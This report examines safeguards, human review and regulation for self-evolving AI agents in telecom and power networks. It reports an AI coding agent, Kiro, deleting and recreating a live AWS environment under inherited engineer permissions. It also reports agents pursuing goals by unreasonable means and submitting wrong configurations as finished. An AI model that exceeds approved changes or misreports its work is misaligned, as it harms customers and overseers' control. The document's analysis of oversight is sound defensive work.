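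Getting such an algorithm onto a radio chip is harder. Mittag, Brechtel and colleagues tried it with the OTFS receiver that NVIDIA's system had found, in *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer* (2026). The receiver's description of the channel alone needed about 63 megabytes of memory, and their chip had about 28 kilobytes available. The original search had not accounted for memory use. A coding agent built on Claude Fable 5 therefore rebuilt the algorithm for a signal grid with 32 positions instead of 4,096. It also rebuilt four conventional receivers for the smaller grid and designed a sixth receiver itself.

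The agent wrote a basic and an optimised version of each, and all 12 programs took exactly the same number of processor cycles on the chip as in the simulator. Three of the six optimised versions took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as the time available. Chen's prepare phase would reject those three, as well as the original 63-megabyte design. The agent's own receiver fitted easily and needed 13.9 percent fewer cycles than the agent's version of NVIDIA's receiver. Their error rates were indistinguishable in the tests.

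The hardware trial also exposed faults in the tests. One script skipped a test when software was missing and then reported success, so a run that had tested nothing could look like a pass. A registry that relied on that script could have admitted an untested component. None of the programs has run in a complete, live radio system, and Mittag and colleagues didn't measure power use.

This route suits gradual improvement better than emergencies. If a new kind of interference appears, the operator has to wait while the AI finds an algorithm, engineers test it on the hardware and someone approves it for the registry. Until then, the link depends on whatever is already registered. Engineers should therefore register at least one slow option that keeps a basic service going in very poor conditions, even if the agent would almost never choose it otherwise.

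## Permissions and human approval when changes outpace review

A registry limits an agent to components that engineers have tested. Most agents have no registry and can run any command that their account on the operator's systems allows.

An agent can be able to make more changes than its account permits, and its account can permit far more than anyone has approved. Suppose an agent is investigating slow traffic on one router. It knows the command language, so it can write a command that deletes any filter on any router. Its account lets it change filters on 40 routers, but a person has approved only one change, to one filter on one router.

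Giving an agent more ability than it needs does little harm if separate software enforces its permissions, but giving it more permission than it needs is more dangerous, because only the agent's own judgement then keeps it to the approved change. If the agent evolves, this danger can grow even when nobody changes its account's permissions. For example, it might write itself a tool that edits all 40 routers in one step, when whoever granted the permission expected it to edit one at a time.

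The agent can also do something different from what the reviewer read. If a reviewer approves a plain-language summary and the agent writes the commands afterwards, nobody has approved the commands. Chen's radio design avoids this by putting a digital fingerprint of the exact code in the manifest. An operator could do the same with configuration commands and have a separate program reject any that don't match the fingerprint.

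### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was involved, but nothing suggests that it had rewritten itself.

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, so it inherited the engineer's permissions. The engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, and quoted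 a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its published reply, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that Amazon earlier said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which leaves open the possibility of an incident in an internal system. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment (a system in live use).

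If Amazon is right, a conventional script or a tired engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, and the remedy is to correct the role. If the Financial Times is right, correcting one role isn't enough, because the next agent will inherit whatever permissions its user has. Companies may give engineers broad permissions for emergencies and trust them not to delete a working system to fix a small fault. An agent that uses an engineer's account gets the same permissions without having earned that trust, so it needs its own account, limited to the task, with separate approval for anything destructive.

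Besides correcting the role, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and, according to The Decoder, added staff training. The Decoder thinks these measures fit poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error. They are weak evidence against Amazon, since a second reviewer catches both people's mistakes and an agent's. But peer review makes up for a weakness in Kiro's own safeguard, which by default asks the engineer who wants the job done for authorisation before Kiro acts.

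Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Such a restriction still works when the reviewer is busy.

### Patches that outran testing

In November 2026, several large organisations struggled to install software changes safely as fast as they arrived. AI models had made software flaws much easier to find, and fixing a flaw usually takes a patch, which is a change to the program. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America had 3,000 employees patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and hired 1,000 contractors to help, according to *'A failure of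 implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

On 16 November, customers of several large American banks reported trouble with their accounts. The next day, an internal network failed at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The people closest to these outages have explained them in different ways:

- Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that AI-related security patching was causing the banking glitches, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.
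- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its internal hardware systems, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*.
- The NSA said its service had degraded during "scheduled routine maintenance", and did not mention AI.
- Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems", in a statement quoted by Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. He named no particular system. A spokesperson for his team went further and told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA and the banking outages.

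Stanciuc also relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. The report cites three people familiar with the talks. The NSA's public statement doesn't rule this out, since installing patches can be routine maintenance. But of the explanations here, only Moynihan's both mentions patching and comes on the record from an affected organisation. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that Warner called his assessment preliminary and gave no technical findings. The air traffic failure of the same month was instead attributed to a router installation.

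Outside experts disagree about how much patching explains the recent outages. In Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, says emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Liz Fong-Jones, of the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker (2026) that the incidents had very little in common. Walker also reports that the outage tracker Downdetector had its busiest week in a year, but the previous 30 days included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

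In these accounts, AI found the flaws, but nobody describes an agent installing the fixes. The episode still matters because self-evolving agents would also propose more changes than human operators can test.

Delaying patches is risky too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that closing a cracked bridge for repairs is disruptive, but less so than letting it collapse. Some patches are more urgent than others, though. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 percent, of the 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, according to a count quoted by Reuters. A company could rush patches for exploited flaws and test the rest properly, if it is ready to speed up a patch as soon as attacks on that flaw begin. It may get little warning of those attacks, because attackers have AI too.

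### Why 2,000 changes a day need 25 reviewers

Suppose a network agent proposes 2,000 changes a day, and a competent person takes six minutes to review each. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The daily work is

2,000 × 6 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

If an agent's changes take 200 hours a day to review, the operator needs 25 reviewers working eight hours each, assuming no breaks, meetings or difficult cases. If the agent works every day of the week and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the operator needs 35.

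An operator with only ten reviewers on duty can spend 2.4 minutes on each change. If the reviewers spend six minutes on each instead, they get through 800 a day and the backlog grows by 1,200. The network also keeps changing while proposals wait, so a change may no longer be safe by the time someone approves it. An outdated check helped cause AWS's October 2025 outage in a similar way.

Even 25 reviewers may not catch many harmful changes. If each reviews 80 changes a day and one change in 1,000 is harmful, the agent proposes two harmful changes a day. Each reviewer sees one on average every 12 or 13 working days, among about 1,000 sound ones, which makes it hard to stay alert. If the reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful changes, two still get through every five days. If they also reject 1 percent of the sound changes, they block about 12 sound changes for every harmful one they block.

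### How well people check automated work

The available figures mostly measure whether people check at all. TechTarget cites a January 2026 survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software and so has an interest in the findings. In the survey, 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48 percent therefore distrusted the code but didn't always check it. If these figures are roughly right, warning developers to be more suspicious won't help much. Time pressure is a more likely reason for the skipped checks. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under strain to deliver faster "end up giving the AI a bit too much latitude".

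A survey of habits doesn't measure how many faults reviewers find when they do look. The cases described earlier are discouraging, since three peer reviews at Nokia missed the rerouting step before the Optus outage, and the evolved workflow that made a coding agent less safe looked harmless when read. But these few failures don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the faults that reviewers caught.

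Reviewers also depend on what the system shows them. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A list of effects, like the list of blocked ports in the earlier filter example, would help reviewers more than a confident summary.

An operator could measure how often its reviewers catch harmful proposals by planting some in the queue, with separate software to make sure that none of them runs. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, the best estimate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. A useful estimate would take hundreds of planted proposals. Planting them might also keep reviewers more alert, since harmful proposals would no longer be so rare.

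### Reviewing fewer changes

Operators can reduce the work in several ways. The table applies each to the same 2,000 proposals, again with invented percentages.

| Arrangement | Changes people review each day | Reviewers needed | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 2,000 | 25 | Faults that reviewers miss |
| Approve whole classes, covering 80% of changes | 400 | 5 | A dangerous change in a class rated safe |
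| Review a random 5% | 100 | 1.25 | Most harmful changes |
| Use automatic gates that refer 3% to people | 60 | 0.75 | Harm that no rule covers |
| Limit the agent to 480 changes a day and review them all | 480 | 6 | Faults that reviewers miss, but fewer of them |

With class approval, a person might approve all antenna tilts of up to two degrees in one district. This works best if software can check whether a change belongs to the class, for example by equipment type and size of change. It works badly if that depends on somebody's estimate of risk, which was wrong at both Rogers and Optus. The agent shouldn't classify its own changes. The class also needs a limit on the total change, because a hundred small tilts could together open a gap in coverage. Approval based on the agent's good record should lapse when the agent rewrites itself.

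Random sampling is better for estimating how often an agent makes bad changes than for preventing them. Suppose a new version starts making one bad change in 100, or 20 a day. The first day's sample has a 64 percent chance of including at least one, but on average 19 of the 20 will go live without review. That may be acceptable for antenna tilts, but not for routing filters.

Automatic gates check every change without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. LeadDev describes policy engines that halt or modify an agent's plan if it breaks a rule, such as a ban on deleting databases. A similar ban on deleting environments would have stopped the deletion the Financial Times described, provided the agent couldn't override it. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, warns in TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". That is true of a rule that exists only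 in the agent's prompt. A rule enforced by the account's permissions is much firmer, but it still covers only the harms that somebody thought to forbid.

A rate limit gives staff time to catch a faulty version of the agent before it makes many changes. At 2,000 changes a day, the agent makes about 83 an hour, so if staff take two hours to notice a fault, about 167 changes are already live. A limit of 20 an hour reduces that to 40. The limit should count the devices or customers affected, because otherwise an agent could pack many edits into one request. A limit of 20 an hour also holds back 1,520 proposed changes a day, many of them useful, and it can't prevent a disaster caused by a single change, like the one at Rogers.

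These methods work better together. An operator could run gates on every change, approve small, reversible changes by class, and check a sample of those afterwards. People would review anything that affects routing, emergency calls, or the agent's own tools and permissions. If that left 100 changes a day for people to review, four reviewers could spend about 19 minutes on each, three times as long as the 25 reviewers had.

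### Agents as first responders

During an outage, even a short review can do harm by delaying the repair. In the earlier invented example, a faulty update blocked 12 emergency calls a minute, so a six-minute review of the repair would leave another 72 calls blocked.

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to most alarms before any person does. Tane says companies have designed their monitoring around how disruptive it is to wake on-call engineers at night, so they set alarms to ignore small changes, such as a 3 percent slowdown. An agent could examine all of these changes, dismiss the false alarms and investigate the rest. It would call an engineer only for a problem it couldn't solve, and would provide the evidence it had already gathered.

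Under Tane's proposal, the agent usually delivers its repair as a proposed code change with the evidence attached, and a person accepts or refuses it. To start, Tane suggests giving an agent read-only access and a single noisy alarm. For two weeks, the agent posts its diagnosis before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineers found something the agent had missed. LeadDev recommends a similar advisory phase. Tane is building a product for this market and so has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, but the trial needs few resources and could show that the agent performs poorly.

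Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an early example of a model diagnosing a fault. An engineer asked the company's model why about 44 software tests weren't running, and it found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. This is a favourable case chosen by the company that sells the model, and the fault was in testing, not in a service that customers were using.

Lorin Hochstein, whose blog Surfing Complexity is quoted earlier on the Optus outage, replied to Tane the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He expects that some teams will put agents on call and that the agents will often succeed. But they would need permission to make repairs without human approval. Hochstein fears that an agent will face a complex fault, fail to recognise that it can't fix it, and keep trying after a repair makes things worse. When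 people finally step in, they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, perhaps while it is still issuing commands.

Hochstein also argues that agents fail in ways colleagues wouldn't expect, citing security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals by means a human colleague would have considered unreasonable. People can usually predict how a workmate will use broad permissions, but Hochstein expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

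Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when to stop. Some of the earlier evidence favours Hochstein. The best agent in the NetConfArena trials sometimes submitted wrong configurations as finished, and the repair agent STRATUS solved far fewer problems when it had to build on its failed attempts. The STRATUS result also supports a version of Tane's plan in which the agent must undo each failed repair before trying another.

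Requiring approval for every repair would address much of Hochstein's worry, but it would bring back the delay and the queue of reviews. Operators could instead approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping a rollout or restoring the settings from an hour earlier. Unlocking the gateway at Optus would have been one such action. The agent could take one of these actions immediately, but if measurements didn't improve, it would have to call a person instead of improvising.

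That person needs a way to cut off the agent's access immediately, through a system the agent can't edit. Cutting off an engineer's account won't be enough if the agent also has its own, and cutting off a shared account could lock out the engineer too. The operator should therefore practise the cut-off in its emergency drills, including while the agent is partway through a repair.

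## What telecommunications regulators require

Operators adopt most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily, but regulators also ask for some of them in binding rules, guidance and investigation findings. Binding rules are law, and a regulator can penalise an operator that breaks them. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, but an operator may do something else if it can justify the choice. Investigation findings explain a single failure and are not legally binding, though they often lead to new rules.

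### AT&T's outage of February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an employee of AT&T Mobility added a new piece of equipment to the live network during a routine maintenance window. By 2:45, the company's customers across the United States had lost voice calls and 5G data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, investigated. The findings in the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) describe mistakes by people and an automatic safety response, with no mention of an AI agent:

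1. One employee configured the equipment wrongly. AT&T's own procedures required a peer review, but nobody carried one out.
2. Another employee loaded the change onto the network, and no control stopped it for lack of approval.
3. Equipment further along lacked a control that would have contained the error, so it passed the bad traffic deeper into the network.
4. The network entered "protect mode", which cut the core off from the radio sites to stop the fault from spreading. This disconnected every device.
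5. Engineers took almost two hours to remove the faulty equipment. All the phones then tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the registration systems.

Full service took at least 12 hours to return. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to 911, the US emergency number. A phone without normal service can usually still call 911 through any network in range, and phones that attached to another company's network did get through. The blocked 911 calls came from phones that attached to AT&T's towers, which had no voice service.

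Protect mode worked as AT&T had designed it, but the FCC faulted the company for not preparing for the recovery, when so many phones would reconnect at once. Rogers had handled this better in 2022 by letting its subscribers back gradually. AT&T's laboratory tests also did not reveal the wrong configuration, and any tests after installation missed a fault that took only three minutes to appear.

Within 48 hours, AT&T had searched its network for other equipment that lacked the control and begun adding it. It later adopted procedures that prevent maintenance work from starting until someone confirms that peer review is complete. The same check would stop an agent from starting unreviewed work, as long as the agent can't issue the confirmation itself. The check may matter even more with an agent, because an agent could write and load a change alone, while at AT&T two people had a chance to notice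 the missing review.

### What US law penalises

When AT&T skipped the peer review, it broke its own procedures. The FCC treats such reviews as voluntary good practice. Its notice of November 2024, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), lists practices that would probably have prevented or reduced the outage:

- a documented plan for backing out of a change
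- a trial in a laboratory that imitates the network and its load
- checks on complex configuration changes before and after they take effect
- written procedures that contractors must follow too

Nearly all the wording is hedged. For example, operators "should consider" the laboratory trial and need a back-out plan "where appropriate". All of these practices have been available to the industry, including AT&T, for almost a decade or longer.

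The binding rules require operators to deliver 911 calls, warn emergency call centres about outages that could affect them, and report large outages to the FCC. The investigators referred the February outage to the FCC's enforcement staff for possible breaches of these rules. No penalty had followed when RCR Wireless published *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice*, its report on an August 2024 settlement.

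That $950,000 settlement concerned a failure on 22 August 2023, not the February outage. The failure lasted 74 minutes and blocked more than 400 emergency calls after a contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of the network during a test. The test did not receive the strict technical review required for planned maintenance because it was not part of any, according to The Star's *AT&T to pay $950,000 to resolve investigation into 911 outage* (2024). Changes made by an agent that adjusts a network all day could also go unreviewed if the operator reviews only scheduled work.

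The FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC* (2024) says the investigation concerned whether AT&T had failed to deliver 911 calls and to warn call centres promptly, not the missing review. Other settlements had a similar focus. Verizon settled over a 104-minute outage in 2022 that stopped hundreds of emergency calls, according to RBR's *FCC Settles Verizon 911 Outage Violations*. The cable company Charter agreed to pay $15 million in a case about outage reports and warnings to call centres, according to Benton Institute's *FCC Settles 911 Rule Investigation with Charter for $15M*. An American operator could therefore let an agent regularly install untested code and face no penalty until calls failed or a report was late.

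An advantage of this approach is that the FCC doesn't have to predict which tests will suit technology that changes every year. It also means the FCC has to learn from failures. In January 2026, after a Verizon outage that lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026) asked the public and emergency services to describe the effects.

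### British guidance on testing and automation

Britain's Communications Act 2003 requires operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risk of outages, prepare for them, and restore service afterwards. The Act does not specify which tests to run, but two guidance documents give more detail.

The first is Ofcom's *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* (2024). An operator can meet its legal duty by other means, but Ofcom expects it to explain why it chose them, and uses the guidance as a starting point when considering enforcement. The guidance therefore has more force than the American list, though neither is law.

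Ofcom expects operators to understand the impact of a change before making it, for instance by testing it at full load in an environment that represents the real network. The test plan should contain specific cases to run before and after the change, with a recorded result for each, and should cover how to deploy the change and how to back it out. Operators should repeat the relevant tests whenever new equipment, software or settings could affect performance or reliability. They should also keep a map of which services depend on which equipment. The map helps only if it is correct, as the wrong inventory entry at Optus showed.

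Ofcom accepts that machine learning could prevent faults or restore service sooner, but warns that automation carries a risk of "catastrophic network failure". After a failure involving AI, it wants the operator to be able to explain the AI's decision, so that the system is less likely to repeat it under the same conditions. Beyond that, it asks for "an appropriate level of diligence", which gives engineers little specific guidance.

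Ofcom updated its resilience guidance on 16 June 2026. The main addition concerns backup power at mobile sites, according to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Telecoms* (2026). Comms Council UK's *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026) lists the risks of automation and AI among its subjects, along with clear accountability from the board down.

The second document is more specific. In June 2026, the government published a revised security code for operators with relevant turnover of at least £50 million. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) classes automation as a likely "Network Oversight Function", meaning a part of the network that controls other critical parts. Operators should monitor changes to such functions in real time and release security updates to them in phases. When they automate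 a task, they should consider:

- whether the task is suitable for automation at all
- whether the data behind its decisions comes from a trusted source
- how to review changes to scripts or configuration
- whether the outputs are as expected
- how easily they could roll back a failed change or return to manual work

The code also calls for alarms when an automated process stops, and for each process to have a named business and operational owner. Every administrative login should be authorised, monitored, limited in time, and tied to a specific purpose or ticket. An account used by software should belong to its task, not to a user. Amazon's coding agent Kiro would not have met that standard because it inherited an engineer's permissions.

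The *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026), from DSIT, the department responsible for the code, states that the law has not changed, although much of the code uses the word "shall" and so reads like law. When the department published the draft, either House of Parliament had 40 days to reject it, according to DSIT's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026). The new measures, including one on checking the inputs and outputs of automation, have staggered deadlines, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Ofcom can direct an operator to explain why it has not followed a code of practice, so ignoring the code would be risky.

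The new text on automation does not distinguish between a fixed script and one that rewrites itself. It says that official security principles for machine learning "equally apply to automation", which avoids arguments about whether a given program counts as AI. But a review of a fixed script remains valid until a person edits the script, while a self-evolving agent may change itself enough overnight to make its review out of date.

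### Australia's rules after the Optus failures

Australia has gone further in making tests compulsory, though mainly to protect emergency calls. Its rules respond to two failures at Optus: a national outage in November 2023 and blocked Triple Zero calls in September 2025. Much of the regime came from the review of the 2023 outage. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) announced new industry rules in October 2025.

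ACMA (2025) describes a code that requires operators to thoroughly test proposed changes that may affect emergency calls. The code is binding, because the regulator registered it and has said it will act against operators that are not ready to comply. Operators must also have remote access and monitoring systems with enough backup to keep working when the core network fails (iTnews, *ACMA cracks down on mobile 000 'camp-on' failures*), a safeguard Rogers lacked in 2022.

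Further binding rules took effect on 1 November 2025. ACMA explains that a site that loses its connection to the core must "wilt", or stop offering service, so that phones search for another network instead of staying on one that can't carry their calls. Operators must not obstruct emergency calls that move to another operator's network, and they must test that these calls connect. If AT&T's towers had wilted in 2024, more of its customers' phones might have reached 911 through other companies.

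Wilting would probably not have helped in September 2025, because Optus's sites were still connected and carrying ordinary calls. The duty to test changes is more relevant to the failure, but it depends on the operator recognising that a change may affect emergency calls, and Nokia had rated the firewall upgrade as having "no impact".

ACMA announced in 2024 that Optus had paid more than A$12 million over the 2023 outage, and has since taken Optus to court over the 2025 failure. ACMA's *Proposed updates to the Emergency Call Service Determination* (2026) would change the rules on phones that can't reach Triple Zero, but not the rules on network changes. A separate review is considering wider testing and reporting duties. In a submission to that review, Optus objects that Telstra, which runs the national emergency call service, answers to the government for it only through a contract that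 is not public. Optus has an interest in sharing the scrutiny, but Telstra's service did fail to detect the missing calls in 2025.

### The European Union's security duties

The main binding law for operators in the European Union is the NIS2 directive of 2022, a cybersecurity law that replaced the security articles in the EU's telecommunications code. Each member state writes the directive into its own law. Its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, so a botched configuration change can count as well as an attack.

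Operators must manage risk through measures that include backups, recovery plans, access control, supplier security, and secure development and maintenance. Senior management must approve and oversee these measures and undergo training. For the most important operators, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The directive does not require a peer review or a rollback test for each change, and it has no special category for changes made by software. A separate law, the EU AI Act, regulates AI systems.

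### Reporting a failure

The reporting duties are more precise than the duties on testing.

| Jurisdiction | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | To the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, and to affected 911 centres as soon as possible | Initial report within 72 hours of discovery and a final one within 30 days |
| United Kingdom | To Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable, if the effect is significant | Evidence of how the operator prepared and responded, when Ofcom seeks it |
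| Australia | Real-time updates on disrupted emergency calls, with one every six hours in the first 24 hours | Detailed report within 45 days |
| European Union | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notice within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report a month after that notice |

All these duties are binding. ChannelNews' *Canberra To Enforce Real-Time Triple Zero Outage Reporting* gives the Australian deadlines. The Australian report must include a plan to reduce the risk of a repeat outage, according to *Government to improve Triple Zero in response to Optus Outage Review*, from Australia's Department of Infrastructure.

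In the United States, mobile carriers must report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and meets one of several other criteria. One is a potential loss of 900,000 user-minutes, equivalent to 30,000 customers losing service for half an hour. Another is a potential effect on a 911 centre. The reports are presumed confidential, so outsiders can't use them to count the outages caused by automation.

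The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2026), adopted in May, changed a separate reporting system that operators use during disasters such as hurricanes. The order replaces ten worksheets with a single form and extends the system to networks built for the emergency services. The system for reporting ordinary outages, including those that follow a bad software change, remains in place.

### An agent that rewrites its load balancer overnight

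Suppose an agent divides a mobile operator's customers among ten registration servers. At 2 a.m. it rewrites its own load-balancing code to save power by switching off idle servers. The new code works well all night, but at 7:30, as people turn on their phones, it sends too many customers to too few servers. For 25 minutes, 40,000 customers have no service, and some emergency calls fail. The agent then detects the problem and restores its old code.

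Someone gave the agent permission to balance the load, but nobody approved the code it rewrote that night. The American duties to deliver calls and report outages do not require anyone to approve such a change. NIS2 requires managers to approve the operator's security measures, which is different from approving a particular code change.

The British draft code comes closest to covering the case. The agent controls critical equipment, so it is probably a Network Oversight Function itself, and its rewrite is a change that the operator should monitor in real time. The operator should also consider how to review changes to scripts, but the code does not require a person to do the review or require it to happen before the change takes effect. An operator could argue that an automatic test was the review. The named owner would still have to answer for the result, even if that person was unaware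 of the change when it happened.

If the agent overwrote its old file, there may be very little record of the change. Under the British code, automated systems should use version control, which keeps every past version of a program, and Ofcom expects a recorded result for each test. These records would show what changed and whether it passed, but not necessarily why the agent made the change, which Ofcom also wants to know after a failure involving AI. The agent's own explanation would be only weak evidence of its reasons.

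In every jurisdiction the operator would need these records to write a credible final report. An American operator has up to 30 days to file it, and in that time an agent that rewrites itself every night could go through 30 more versions. The operator should therefore store each version, its test results and the measurements it acted on where the agent can't edit them.

Ofcom advises operators to avoid working during busy hours, and working at night protects customers. But a trial on the live network at 2 a.m. shows little about how the system will perform under heavier traffic at 7:30 a.m. Ofcom's guidance also calls for tests at full load, which the operator could run by replaying the previous morning's traffic on a copy of the system. The operator should also test reverting to the old code. In Australia, testing would be mandatory in this case because registration servers can affect whether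 an emergency call gets through.

An operator that followed this guidance would have to repeat the tests every time the agent rewrote its code. If a full set takes three nights, the agent can't responsibly install new code every night. Testing may limit how fast an agent evolves more than any rule about AI does.

The operator must report a failure even if another company supplied the agent. The British code, for example, keeps responsibility with the operator when third parties manage its equipment. But some failures may not be reportable everywhere. In the United States, an outage that affects 40,000 customers for 25 minutes is large enough to report, at a million user-minutes, but falls short of the 30-minute minimum. If the agent made a similar mistake on ten mornings and each was repaired as quickly, customers would lose more than four hours of service in total, but no single outage would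 be reportable and the regulator might not see the pattern.

The agent could also detect an outage before any employee knows about it. If the agent detects the fault at 7:31 and nobody reads its alarm until 9:30, the operator might claim to have discovered the outage at 9:30, which would allow about two more hours to notify the FCC. An operator can avoid that argument by counting the reporting deadline from the agent's first alarm and having separate software alert the staff who file the reports.

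## Electricity rules, AI law and pre-approved updates

An operator that has to repeat its tests every time an agent rewrites itself would save a lot of time if a regulator could approve some of the updates in advance. The regulator would need a description precise enough to judge an update before it is written. The rules for power grids, AI systems, medical devices and aircraft differ on advance approval, and under some of them no outside body approves anything beforehand.

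### Changing the computers that run the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A utility authorises individual changes to its own computers without approval from either body, and keeps records that auditors examine later.

NERC's standard for such changes is CIP-010. The version now in force requires a baseline configuration for each important control system, listing its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. If a change departs from the baseline, the utility must:

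1. authorise and document the change
2. work out beforehand which cyber security controls it could affect
3. check afterwards that those controls still work
4. update the baseline within 30 days.

For the systems that matter most to the grid, the utility must also test the change first and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

An agent's code would count as installed software, but the list doesn't clearly cover its prompts, its memory or a model that runs on a supplier's computers. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's model update can change the advice an operator sees without changing the baseline. The same can happen when a supplier switches on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier.

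The next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, drops the list. Instead, a utility must authorise any change that alters how certain cyber security controls behave, and the utility defines which changes those are. NERC's examples include software updates and new password rules. NERC accepts "change records authorizing systems to automate changes" as evidence of authorisation, so a utility could apparently authorise an agent once and let it make many changes. The utility must still test each change to the most important systems before making it, and must record how its test environment differs from the real one.

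The 35-day check also remains, but an agent that rewrites itself every night could go through 35 versions between checks. If the standing authorisation covers those rewrites, the check may find no unauthorised changes to investigate.

Both versions of the standard are about security. If an agent rewrites the program that decides which power lines to switch off in an emergency, without changing the network ports, passwords or logs, the new program could pass every check in CIP-010 and still switch off the wrong line.

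FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved CIP-010-5 and ten related standards in March 2026. NERC had asked for the changes mainly because operators can create and move virtual machines (software versions of physical computers) so easily that a fixed list for each one is hard to maintain.

But FERC was concerned that utilities could exempt themselves from some of the package's requirements without telling anyone. These requirements apply only "per system capability", so a utility can skip one that its equipment can't meet and choose its own alternative. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, and a closed AI product might qualify too. FERC ordered NERC to set criteria for the exception, require utilities to report each use, and send FERC an annual summary. A standing authorisation for an agent raises a similar concern, but the new reports cover only the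 exception.

The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), and the standards become mandatory in 2028. Utilities can adopt them early on one of three dates, the first of which was in late November 2026.

### Who may act in the control room

NERC also requires companies that run the grid in real time to staff their control desks with certified operators. Software can't hold a certificate, but the rule doesn't ban automatic action. CIP-010-5, for example, applies to equipment that disconnects 300 megawatts or more of demand "without human operator initiation". Such equipment follows fixed rules that people design in advance. For one class of automatic protection scheme, NERC requires a regional coordinator to review the design before a company installs it or changes how it functions.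 If an agent redesigned such a scheme, each change to how it functions would need a new review first.

The certification rule doesn't address cases where an agent makes most of the decisions while a certified operator watches. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is clearer, though it isn't binding. It gives the operator the final say on any action that AI generates. That works for advice about the next hour's power flows, but no operator can approve a response to a fault that must be cleared in a fraction of a second, so the grid relies on automatic equipment with fixed rules for those faults.

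Later statements from the industry are similar. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for NERC's regional body in Texas, Dziho (2026) calls AI a tool and "not a replacement for engineers or operators", and advises utilities to fit it into existing standards. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expected rules to lag behind adoption. They suggest that actions with serious consequences may need a fallback and a manual mode, while customer energy reports can be more automated.

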